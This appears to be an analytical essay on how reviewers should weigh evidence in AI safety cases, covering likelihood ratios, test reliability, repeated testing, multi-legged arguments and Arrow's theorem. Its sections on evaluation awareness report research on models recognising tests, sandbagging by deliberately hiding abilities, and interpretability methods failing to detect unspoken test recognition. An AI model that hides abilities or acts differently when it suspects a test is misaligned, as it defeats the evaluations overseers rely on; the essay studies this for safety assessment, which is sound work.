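Suppose two reviewers both give a test an even chance of working, and both think it would return "safe" half the time if broken. The first considers the claim 90 per cent probable and the second only 10 per cent. When the test returns "safe", the first reviewer's confidence in the claim rises from 90 to 96 per cent, and her trust in the test rises from 50 to 64 per cent. The second reviewer's confidence in the claim rises from 10 to 25 per cent, but his trust in the test falls from 50 to 17 per cent.

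The likelihood ratio of this result is 3 for both reviewers, so by that measure its strength does not depend on the prior for the claim. But the prior affects what the test's later results are worth. If the same test returns "safe" for a second, unrelated claim, the ratio will be 4.6 for the first reviewer and only 1.4 for the second. They started with the same opinion of the test, and they now disagree about its next result because they had different priors for the first claim. (Repeated results about a single claim raise further problems, because they may share the same fault.)

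### How well is the reliability itself known?

The likelihood ratio doesn't reflect how well supported the reviewer's estimate of r is. Suppose one reviewer is sure that r is 0.9, while another thinks it equally likely to be 0.8 or 1. For a single result, the ratio depends only on the average r, which is 0.9 for both, so both get a ratio of 19 when a is 0.5.

Two laboratories can have the same estimate of a test's reliability, r, but revise it by different amounts when they learn more. Suppose one laboratory has examined 10 past uses of its test and found that it worked in 9, while another has examined 1,000 uses of a different test and found that it worked in 900. Both estimate r at 0.9. Each then examines two more uses and finds that the test failed both times. The first laboratory's estimate drops to 0.75, and the likelihood ratio of a "safe" result drops from 19 to 7. The second laboratory's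 estimate hardly changes, and its ratio is still about 18.6.

This is the same kind of uncertainty about a probability that affected people's judgements in the experiments by Tentori, Crupi and Osherson. It matters to a reviewer, particularly when the test seems good. With a at 0.5, raising r from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the ratio only from 3 to about 3.4, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the ratio from 19 to 39, and at 0.99 the ratio is 199. The highest ratios therefore depend on small differences in r that are hard to establish without a lot of checking. Reliability in the sense of r is part of confirmation, but a reviewer has to report the quality of the evidence for r separately.

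### Weak elicitation and poor proxies

When a test of an AI system's abilities goes wrong, the usual result is "safe". If the testers word the task badly or give the model poor tools, the model fails whether or not it has the ability. So a, the probability that a model without the ability fails, is close to 1, and the likelihood ratio is roughly 1 divided by the probability that the testers would miss the ability if the model had it. Testers who would miss it 60 per cent of the time produce a ratio of about 1.7, and testers who cut that to 10 per cent with more effort produce a ratio of 10, although both would report the same result, that the model failed.

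Elicitation can make a large difference even when the task is only to answer a question. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026, with co-authors from the British government's AI Security Institute) tested whether models can tell records of tests from records of real use by showing them transcripts and asking where these came from. On transcripts from two benchmarks, one for software engineering and one for professional work, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motivation behind the interaction. When asked about the interaction's origin, it identified the same transcripts as tests around 90 per cent of the time or more. A tester who had asked only about motivation would have badly underestimated the model. Another question was useful for five of the six models compared, but GPT-5.4's answers to it were no better than chance.

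Proxy validity enters the model through two more probabilities. In Bovens and Hartmann's full version, the instrument does not examine the claim directly. It checks some consequence of the claim, which holds with probability p if the claim is true and q if it is false. The ratio becomes:

[pr + (1 − r)a] / [qr + (1 − r)a]

In the dossier about breaking into computer networks, the automated runs checked whether the model fails short, tidy practice tasks. Suppose a model without the ability would certainly fail them, so p is 1, but a model with it would fail 30 per cent of the time because the tasks call for different skills, so q is 0.3. With r at 0.9 and a at 0.5, the ratio falls from 19 to about 3. The ratio can never exceed p divided by q, so even an instrument that always worked would get only 3.3. Developers therefore can't make up for a poor proxy by running the test more carefully.

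Li and colleagues found a proxy problem in their own field, where measurements of how test-like transcripts of real use seemed partly reflected writing style. Which model had written a transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation, enough to change the ranking of the models under study. Earlier work had collected such transcripts from a mixture of AI models and assumed that this made no difference.

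### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. Li and colleagues point out that recognising a test can also have the opposite effects. A model may misbehave because it knows a simulation has no real consequences, or it may use its knowledge of the test to cheat and appear more capable than it is.

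Sandbagging is a particular problem for the formula because Bovens and Hartmann's basic model assumes that whether the test works has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. An AI model that can break into well-defended networks is probably also better at spotting a test. Suppose the test works 90 per cent of the time on models without the ability but only half the time on models with it, and always returns "safe" when it fails. Every harmless model gets a "safe" result, and so do half of the dangerous ones, so the ratio is 2. Assuming the test works 90 per cent of the time on all models would give a ratio of 10. Trying the test on harmless models would not reveal the mistake, because they get "safe" results whether the test works or not.

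Estimates of how often models recognise tests depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to rate how much 746 transcripts looked like tests, then calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript above a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. This method measures how well models can recognise tests when asked, and it assumes that they answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

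Another method is to count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. These rates vary widely. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the rate for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a rate of roughly 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests.

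A low rate of mentioning tests is not very reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0 per cent to 2.3 per cent. A reviewer who saw only the second pair of figures would think that the newer model recognised tests less often.

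Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's latest figures of this kind, from its automated behavioural audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43 per cent of transcripts showed internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. According to Anthropic, this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

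None of these rates is a value for 1 − r, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability recognises 40 per cent of tests. If it hid the ability every time it recognised one, it would get a "safe" result in at least 40 per cent of tests, and the likelihood ratio could be at most 2.5. If it hid the ability in only one in ten of those cases, the limit would be 25. Reviewers need to know how much recognition changes behaviour, but cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

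The evidence on that question is mixed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. Some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but other evaluations changed little. The result is hard to interpret because checking for a test may be part of how the model spots people trying to misuse it, in which case it would also do this in real use. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which changing a model's awareness of tests changed its safety-related behaviour, and another in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers. Most of this work studies how models choose to behave, so it provides less information about whether they hide abilities, which is what matters for the claim about computer networks.

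If testers could tell in which runs a model had recognised the test, they could discard those runs. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether existing methods can detect this recognition. They trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then applied three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, without giving them any information about the sign. None of the methods consistently did better than chance.

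That result depends on the sign being a good label, and there is some doubt about that. With a prompt reminding it of its identity, the model added the sign for nearly all of the questions from one multiple-choice exam, but for only 5 per cent of the prompts in a well-known safety test and 15 per cent of ordinary user conversations. It seems to have responded mostly to questions that looked like exam questions. Those cues are conspicuous, however, and the methods still failed to detect the model's reaction to them reliably.

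For now, a tester may get a "safe" result with no good way to tell whether the test worked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who faced this problem and declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

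## What does more evidence add?

A reviewer who doubts whether a test worked will often ask for more tests. How much they help depends on the evidence she already has. A further result sometimes adds almost nothing, and it can make her less confident in a claim it appears to support.

### The amount of evidence behind a probability

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the argument for it, meaning the amount of relevant evidence the argument contains. *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (Peden, 2018) gives the example of a weather report. A forecast that tomorrow will be calm makes wind less probable but increases the weight, because it adds evidence about tomorrow's wind. Safety engineers often use the word differently. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby,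 2022) uses "weight" to mean confirmation when it requires the weight of evidence to cross a threshold.

Weight can differ when the probability is the same, as it did for the two laboratories, one of which had checked 10 past uses of its test and the other 1,000. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated this with a bag of red and black beans. A half-red sample of either 2 or 1,000 beans suggests that half the bag is red, but the larger sample carries more weight.

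Karl Popper thought that his 1958 "paradox of ideal evidence", which Stigler (2024) quotes in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, refuted the view that probabilities measure rational belief. The paradox concerns a penny with no known tosses. With no reason to favour either side, the probability of heads on some future toss is one half. Then someone tosses the penny a million times, and almost exactly half the tosses land heads. The probability for the future toss is still one half, so the million tosses have not confirmed at all that it will land heads. Popper was attacking the assumption that degrees of rational belief fall on a one-dimensional scale, like temperatures.

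### Replies to Popper

The statistician Jimmie Savage wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox, because the tosses change the probability of getting two heads in a row. Suppose someone starts out thinking every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. She gives two heads a probability of one third, since a first head would be evidence that the coin favours heads. After seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, she gives two heads a probability of almost exactly one quarter.

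The tosses also raise the probability that the coin's chance of heads is between 45 and 55 per cent, from 10 per cent to 99.8 per cent. According to Stigler, Popper looked only at the average of the possible biases, whereas Bayesians reason with the whole distribution. Similarly, long testing in a safety case may barely change the probability that the next request will go well, but greatly raise the probability that the failure rate is below some limit.

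The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure of this stability, which he called resilience. It is 1 minus the largest change that any new information from a chosen range would make to a probability. For example, the range could be the possible results of ten more coin tosses. For someone who has seen no tosses and considers every bias equally likely, ten heads in a row would raise the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.92, so the initial 0.5 has a resilience of 0.58. After 1,000 balanced tosses, the same ten heads would raise the probability from 0.5 to only 0.505, so its resilience before those ten tosses is 0.995.

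A probability can be resilient just because the person holding it is stubborn, so resilience is not quite the same as weight. Savage pointed out that someone who gives two heads in a row a probability of one quarter, three heads one eighth and so on will never learn anything from tossing the coin. That rigidity is reasonable after a million tosses but not before the first. To tell whether a resilient probability reflects a lot of evidence, a reviewer has to know how the person arrived at it.

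The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes three properties of evidence: balance, weight and specificity. Balance is how decisively the data favour the claim or its negation, and it affects the probability of the claim. Weight is the amount of relevant data, and it affects how concentrated and stable the probabilities are. Specificity is how well the data distinguish the claim from its alternatives, and unspecific data leave a range of probabilities open.

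Specificity helps with a dispute about whether new evidence always increases weight, as Keynes assumed. Peden describes an urn with 100 lottery tickets, 10 of them blue, so the probability of drawing a blue ticket is 0.1. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the proportion of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. On a measure Henry Kyburg suggested, weight is 1 minus the width of the range of probabilities, so it falls from 1 to 0.2. Peden concludes that relevant evidence can reduce weight. One could also say that there is now more evidence but it is less specific. A reviewer would be in a similar position if she knew that a filter missed 1 per cent of harmful requests overall, and then learned that the product was for speakers of a language in which it might miss anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent.

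These replies represent the quantity of evidence by the spread of the probabilities and by how they would change with new evidence. The probability of a single claim can't show that quantity, so a reviewer who reports only that number leaves out whether it rests on two beans or a thousand.

### What repetition buys

Repeated tests can strongly confirm a claim if they are independent, meaning that the result of one test does not affect the probability of the others once we assume the claim is true, or once we assume it is false. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so five "safe" results with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243. A reviewer who began 50 per cent confident in the claim would end 99.6 per cent confident.

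Now suppose that the tests may share a flaw that would make every one of them return "safe". Let r be the probability that they don't, so the probability of the flaw is 1 − r. If the claim is false, the tests will still all return "safe" with a probability of at least 1 − r. If the claim is true, the probability of that result can't be more than 1. So the combined likelihood ratio is at most:

1 / (1 − r)

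If there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests share a flaw, the ratio cannot exceed 20, however many tests the developer runs. The table shows how quickly the ratio approaches that limit if a safe model always passes and a sound test wrongly passes an unsafe model a third of the time.

| "Safe" results | No shared flaw | 1% chance of flaw | 5% chance of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
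| 2 | 9 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 71 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.8 | 19.99 |
| Limit | none | 100 | 20 |

If the chance of a shared flaw is 5 per cent, the first five tests provide nearly all the confirmation that repetition can provide. The several thousand automated runs in the dossier about computer networks could easily share a flaw, since they use similar tasks and the same scoring program. At that point the developer would do better to investigate the possible flaw than to run more tests. It could, for example, try the tests on a model that certainly has the ability. If this reduced the chance of a shared flaw from 5 to 1 per cent, the limit on confirmation from repetition would rise from 20 to 100.

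### How much failure-free testing shows

Engineers use long runs without failure to put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. If the system fails on each trial with probability s, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − s)ⁿ. For small s this is close to e^(−sn), which equals 0.05 when sn is about 3. So if the failure rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. After n trials without a failure, statisticians therefore say that the rate is below 3/n "with 95 per cent confidence". At that level of confidence, it takes about 3,000 failure-free trials to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials, and about three billion to show that it fails less than once in a billion.

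Confidence in this sense is a property of the method, not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on a prior. But the two numbers are similar if the prior treats every failure rate as equally likely. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) cites a calculation with this prior, in which 4,602 failure-free trials make it 99 per cent probable that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. With the same prior, a system that has completed n trials without failure has a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) of completing another n, so a system that has survived 3,000 trials has only about an even chance of surviving the next 3,000.

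The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers notice every failure. It also assumes that the test inputs represent real use, which Littlewood and Wright assume in their own model while admitting that it is unrealistic. The system must also stay the same throughout, so a developer who fixes a fault or updates a model should start counting again.

Even if all of this holds, testing can't establish the lowest failure rates. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that their earlier work responded to a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. They argued in that earlier work, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), that such requirements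 are often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Buhl and colleagues used a yearly limit of one in ten million in their sketch of an AI safety case, which would take about thirty million years without a catastrophe to show.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove faults, but they found that this also requires too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if several versions fail together. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 trials, and did so independently, they would fail together once in ten billion. But to check that the failures are independent, engineers would have to run enough trials to detect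 joint failures that rare, which again requires too much testing.

### When a different kind of evidence helps

Developers can also look for evidence of a different kind. Bayes' theorem shows when this is worth more than repetition. Write E₁ for the first item and E₂ for the second:

P(H | E₁ & E₂) = P(H | E₁) × P(E₂ | H & E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The second item of evidence, E₂, multiplies the probability of the claim by the last fraction. This fraction is largest when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely given both E₁ and the claim.

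Suppose a model passes a first test, which raises the probability that it lacks a certain ability to 60 per cent, and that a model without the ability would pass any further test. The developer could run nearly the same test again. A model that has the ability but passed the first test would pass this one 90 per cent of the time, so the overall probability of a pass is 96 per cent. A pass would raise the probability that the model lacks the ability from 60 to only 62.5 per cent. The developer could instead run a different test, which a model with the ability would pass only 25 per cent of the time. The overall probability of a pass is then 70 per cent, and a pass would raise the probability that the model lacks the ability from 60 to 86 per cent.

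The second test does better because it is likely to catch a model that fooled the first. A test can differ from the first without doing this. For example, a new team with new tasks adds little if a model that hides its abilities would hide them from both teams.

Philosophers disagree about whether varied evidence always confirms more than repeated evidence, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions in their model, where a broken test gives random answers. Suppose a test has only a 30 per cent chance of working, and returns "safe" 10 per cent of the time if broken. Two "safe" results from this test have a likelihood ratio of about 44, whereas one "safe" result from each of two such tests gives a ratio of about 28. A broken test would return "safe" twice only 1 per cent of the time, so the repeated result is good evidence that the test works.

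The exception depends on those random answers, an assumption that Claveau criticises. If a broken test gives the same answer every time, its second result adds nothing and the ratio stays at about 5, so varied evidence gives stronger support. AI systems are probably closer to this case, because a badly worded task tends to mislead testers in the same way each time. But Claveau also found that when tests can be partly independent, more independence doesn't always give more confirmation.

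### When supporting evidence lowers confidence

Engineers have long built systems with two different channels, so that one can work if the other fails. Such a system is always at least as reliable as its better channel. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood asked whether a safety argument can benefit from diversity in a similar way. Littlewood and Wright later analysed a diverse argument in detail.

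Littlewood and Wright consider an argument with two parts, or "legs", for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. One leg is a long series of tests without failures. The other is a formal verification, which checks the system against its specification. The verification can be misleading if the specification is wrong, and so can the tests if the oracle, the procedure that decides whether the system passed each test, is wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume pessimistically that every system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

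In one example, the probability that the claim is false is 0.12 with either leg alone and 0.045 with both. This is a large improvement, but treating the legs as independent and multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.014.

The example also makes the generous assumption that the oracle is less likely to be wrong when the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the two as positively associated, but the probabilities they list give the oracle a 29 per cent chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong and a 62 per cent chance if it is right. With a positive association of the same size, their formula gives a remaining doubt of about 0.09. A positive association seems more realistic, because people who misunderstand what a system should do are likely to make the same mistake in both the specification and the oracle. In another of their examples,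 which does have a positive association, adding verification to testing reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062.

Adding a second leg can even reduce confidence in a claim. In another example, the claim has a prior probability of 80 per cent. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96 per cent. Adding successful verification to those tests would lower the probability from 99.96 to 96.7 per cent.

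This happens because the successful verification raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent. In the example, every system passes verification against a wrong specification, while an imperfect system has very little chance of passing against a correct one, and perfect systems are rare. If the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, in which case the 10,006 tests provide no evidence. A wrong specification also makes it more likely that the system itself is bad.

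So the effect requires both doubts that link the two legs and a second result that is easier to get when something has gone wrong. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding failure-free tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, and they suspect that none exists in their model. They proved that adding the tests can't lower confidence in the stronger claim that the system never fails.

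They also doubt that real experts would hold all the beliefs in their example, such as near-certainty at the outset that the specification is correct. But the result does not seem to depend on near-certainty. In another example from the same paper, the specification starts with only a 57 per cent chance of being correct. The tests alone raise the probability of the claim from 59 to 71 per cent. Successful verification then lowers it to 67 per cent, although verification alone would have raised it from 59 to 67 per cent.

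In Keynes's terms, the reviewer who has both results has more evidence but less confidence. If the developer in the earlier example had left the verification out of its safety case, it could have reported 99.96 per cent, and the reviewer could not have told from that figure that she was missing a reason to doubt it.

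## Can confirmation, reliability and quantity be merged into one order?

The best argument for merging confirmation, reliability and quantity is that a reviewer with a complete probabilistic model of her evidence can calculate one number for all the evidence about a claim. Her likelihoods already allow for broken tests and shared flaws, so she does not need separate scores for the three properties.

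### One number for one claim

The number is the joint likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood ratio of all the results taken together. For three results it is:

P(A & B & C | H) / P(A & B & C | ¬H)

In the dossier about breaking into computer networks, H is the claim that the model lacks this ability. A is the favourable result from the automated runs, B the one from the experts' attempts, and C the one from the internal study. Suppose a model without the ability would certainly produce all three, while a model with the ability would produce A 25 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C 20 per cent. Taken separately, A, B and C then have likelihood ratios of 4, 10 and 5, so B ranks first, then C, then A.

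This order already accounts for reliability and quantity. The 20 per cent for the internal study includes the chance that its method does not work, and the ratio of 4 covers all the automated runs together.

If the three results were independent, their joint ratio would be 4 × 10 × 5, or 200. But a model that hides its ability well enough to fool the experts would probably fool the automated runs too. If it always did, a model with the ability would get past both 10 per cent of the time instead of 2.5 per cent, and A and B together would have a ratio of 10, the same as B alone. If C is independent of the other two, the joint ratio for all three would then be 50.

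Even in this model, the order of the items depends on what evidence the reviewer already has. B is stronger than C if she has nothing else. But once she has A, adding B raises the ratio from 4 to 10, while adding C raises it to 20. A reviewer who asks for the strongest evidence therefore has to say whether she means the strongest on its own or the most useful addition.

To rank every possible selection from ten results with this model, the reviewer would also need 1,023 probabilities that assume the claim is true and another 1,023 that assume it is false. She would need far fewer if some results were independent, but then she would have to justify that assumption.

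Reviewers must also agree on the likelihoods. If they think the experts would miss the ability between 5 and 30 per cent of the time, the ratio for B could be anywhere from about 3.3 to 20, and they can't tell whether B is stronger than C. Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, argues that scientists often can't determine likelihoods at all. They have to weigh the evidence's quality, relevance and agreement with other evidence, and he thinks there are equally rational ways of doing so that contradict each other. His argument is probably too pessimistic about tests that developers can try on models known to have the ability, since they can count how often the tests miss it. It is more convincing about the internal study, because researchers have little experience of how often such methods fail.

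Even a complete model leaves out the quantity of evidence, since a single result can have the same likelihood ratio as a thousand mixed results taken together. The model also orders evidence for only one claim. An order across claims also depends on which measure of confirmation is used.

### Three scores for each item

A reviewer without such a model might treat confirmation, reliability and quantity as separate criteria and score each item out of 10.

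| | Confirmation | Reliability | Quantity | Equal weights | Confirmation doubled | Reliability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: automated runs | 4 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| B: expert attempts | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 25 | 23 |
| C: internal study | 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 22 | 24 |

One item dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. None of A, B and C dominates another, so dominance leaves them unranked. A fourth item with scores of 3, 5 and 2 would come last whatever positive weights the reviewer chose, because all three dominate it. Dominance requires only an order on each criterion, not numerical scores.

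Weighting the criteria does produce a ranking, but each set of weights in the table puts a different item first. Even equal weights, which may look neutral, give a fragile result. If the reviewer cut the weight of quantity by a fifth, B would overtake A, with 16.4 points against 16.2. She might also change the weights without noticing, for example by splitting reliability into two criteria, one for whether the test works and one for how well it represents the claim. If each item got its old reliability score on both, reliability would count double and C would come first.

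The totals may also count reliability twice, since confirmation scores based on likelihood ratios already reflect it. They may count quantity twice too, if the likelihood ratio for the automated runs covers all of them.

She could avoid this by scoring confirmation as though every test worked, but then adding the scores can rank worthless results first. A test that certainly does not work might get 10 for confirmation, 0 for reliability and, because testers ran it thousands of times, 9 for quantity. Its total of 19 would be higher than any in the dossier. Multiplying the scores would at least give this test zero. It would give A 180 points, B 144 and C 96.

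### Haack's three dimensions

The philosopher Susan Haack gives a more general reason to doubt that evidence can be ranked in a single order. Her paper *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence* (2001) compares scientific evidence to a crossword. How reasonable an entry is depends on how well it fits the clue and the entries that cross it, how plausible those entries are in their own right, and how much of the crossword is finished.

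She distinguishes three corresponding dimensions in the quality of a person's evidence for a claim. Supportiveness is how strongly the evidence favours the claim, which she ties to how well the two fit together in an explanation. Independent security is how well warranted the person's reasons are, apart from any support the claim itself gives them. Comprehensiveness is how much of the relevant evidence the person has.

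These are close to confirmation, reliability and quantity, but comprehensiveness depends on what evidence is missing as well as on how much there is. Thousands of runs on short tasks could be less comprehensive than a few dozen runs that include long tasks.

Evidence can score as high as possible on one dimension and still not settle the question. A black swan at Perth airport is a conclusive reason to reject the claim that all swans are white. But Haack counts evidence as decisive only if it is also perfectly secure and includes everything relevant, so a reviewer might still ask who saw the swan.

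Haack concludes that there is "no guarantee of a linear ordering" of rival claims by how well warranted they are, because each may do well on a different dimension. She adds that the dimensions interact, since evidence with large gaps is often less supportive too, and highly supportive evidence is often rather insecure. When someone holds a reason only weakly, Haack counts the reason at full strength and lets its lower security reduce its contribution. If she also added "probably" to its wording, she would discount the same doubt twice, much as the reviewer did with her scores.

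Her argument shows that several dimensions don't automatically produce an order, but it doesn't rule one out. A box has three dimensions, yet people can rank boxes by volume, which measures how much each one holds. A Bayesian could say that the posterior probability plays a similar role for evidence, since it represents how far a reviewer should believe the claim.

The posterior does not capture everything a reviewer may want to know, though. Haack distinguishes the evidence that most favours a claim from the evidence that best indicates whether the claim is true. She judges the second kind by how secure and comprehensive it is, regardless of which side it supports. In 1944 the biologist Oswald Avery had experimental results indicating that genes are made of DNA rather than protein. Haack considers his evidence the best anyone had on both hypotheses, although it favoured one and counted against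 the other. A reviewer who ranked evidence by confirmation would put his results near the top for the DNA hypothesis and near the bottom for the protein hypothesis.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is no fully satisfactory way to combine several people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking. Philosophers have since applied his theorem to science in two ways.

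Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats criteria such as simplicity and accuracy as the voters and scientific theories as the options. Stegenga treats kinds of evidence as the voters and hypotheses as the options. For example, scientists might use patterns of infection, animal experiments and mathematical models to decide whether influenza spreads by contact, by large droplets or through the air.

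Okasha's version can be adapted to ranking evidence, with confirmation, reliability and quantity as the voters and A, B and C as the options. Stegenga's theorem is about which hypothesis the evidence as a whole supports best, so a reviewer cannot use it to determine whether she can rank the evidence itself.

Arrow's conditions apply to a rule that turns the order of the items on each criterion into an overall order, possibly with ties. The rule must work for every possible combination of orders (unrestricted domain). If one item is better than another on every criterion, it must be better overall (the Pareto condition). The overall order of two items must depend only on how they compare with each other on each criterion (independence of irrelevant alternatives). There must be no criterion on which being better than another item always makes an item better overall (non-dictatorship). Arrow's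 theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three items.

Majority voting across the criteria does not always produce an order. In the dossier, B beats C on two of the three criteria, B beats A on two, and C beats A on two. The majority order is therefore B, C, A, although A had the highest total with equal weights. But if A's reliability score were 7 instead of 5, A would beat B on reliability and quantity. B would still beat C, and C would still beat A, so no item would rank first.

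The theorem means that any rule for all dossiers will break at least one of the conditions, though reviewers can still rank this particular dossier by majority voting. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, argues that such theorems matter in practice only when the orders actually form a cycle of this kind. He also points out that scientists, unlike people running an election, can see the orders before they choose a rule. A reviewer with a single dossier can do this too, but an organisation that wants to fix a scoring rule in advance can't.

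### Richer scores

Arrow's rules use only the order of the items on each criterion. If the scores show only that order, the reviewer could change A's score for quantity from 9 to 7, since A would still have the most evidence. But with equal weights the totals would become 16, 17 and 16, and B would come first instead of A.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that a rule can meet versions of Arrow's conditions if it uses richer information. More precise scores on each criterion are enough only if they are also comparable across criteria, so that a gain of one point in reliability can offset a loss of one point in quantity. Okasha applies this to science, but admits that comparing a theory's simplicity with its accuracy sounds odd. It is no easier to say how many extra test runs would make up for a given loss of reliability.

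Even if reviewers can make these comparisons, they still have to choose the weights. All three sets of weights in the table avoid Arrow's problem, but each ranks a different item first. Okasha finds the same difficulty in choosing between scientific theories. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists can agree on the criteria for a good theory, weigh them differently and all be rational. Sen's approach avoids the apparent conclusion of Arrow's theorem that no rule is acceptable, but it leaves many acceptable rules to choose from.

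Multiplying the scores avoids the need for a common unit. Doubling every score for quantity would double all three products and leave their order unchanged. Okasha notes that Arrow's problem disappears for scores like these, provided they are never negative, zero means none, and a score of 8 means twice as much as a score of 4. But the reviewer must still decide how much each criterion matters. If she squares the confirmation scores before multiplying, the products become 720, 1,152 and 576, and B ranks first instead of A.

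*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a different way to avoid the impossibility result, using shared verbal grades. Suppose a reviewer calls scores of 8 or more strong, scores from 5 to 7 fair, and anything lower weak. Each of the three items in the dossier then has one strong grade, one fair and one weak, so they tie if the criteria count equally. Boyer Kassem (2026) continues the debate in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*.

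### Relaxing the conditions

A rule might not need to work for every combination of orders. Okasha considers cases where two criteria always give opposite orders, but doubts that this happens often enough to help. In the dossier, the order on reliability is C, B, A, and the order on quantity is the reverse. If the two orders were opposite in every dossier, majority voting would never produce a cycle. But reliability and quantity would always cancel out, so confirmation would decide every comparison, which the non-dictatorship condition forbids.

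The philosopher Michael Morreau objected to Okasha's argument because criteria can rank a given set of theories in only a few ways. He thinks a rule for choosing between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, should not have to work for every conceivable ranking. The objection partly applies to evidence too, since thousands of runs will always outnumber a handful of expert attempts.

Majority voting can still produce a cycle if only the order on quantity is fixed, because the cycle described above has the same order on quantity as the original dossier. If the reviewer also fixes the orders on confirmation and reliability, the theorem no longer applies, but its conditions then do little to help her choose an overall order. The Pareto condition, for example, rules nothing out, because no item in the dossier beats another on all three criteria. Morreau's objection therefore avoids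 the impossibility, but the reviewer still needs to weight the criteria.

Some philosophers and economists blame the independence condition instead. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees with Okasha that the theorem results from a problem with information, but denies that the problem lies in the inputs. Lehtinen cites the mathematician Donald Saari's objection that the condition makes a rule treat each pair of options in isolation, so the rule can't use the fact that each voter's ranking is consistent.

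The Borda count always produces an order, though sometimes with ties, but it breaks this condition. With three items, each item gets three points for every criterion on which it comes first, two for every second place and one for every third. In the dossier, B gets 7 points, C gets 6 and A gets 5. If new information changed C's scores to 3, 4 and 5, A and B would tie with 7 points each, although nothing about either of them had changed. This would be hard to justify to a developer who wants to know whether the automated runs are stronger evidence than the expert attempts.

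### When one criterion may decide

Okasha also considers ranking the criteria by priority, so that each one only breaks ties on those above it. A strict empiricist, for example, might judge theories first by their fit with the data and consider simplicity only when they fit equally well. This satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, but Okasha rejects it because data contain errors, so the theory that fits most closely is not necessarily better. Putting quantity first would be a worse mistake, since a slightly larger set of poor tests would outrank a smaller set of excellent ones.

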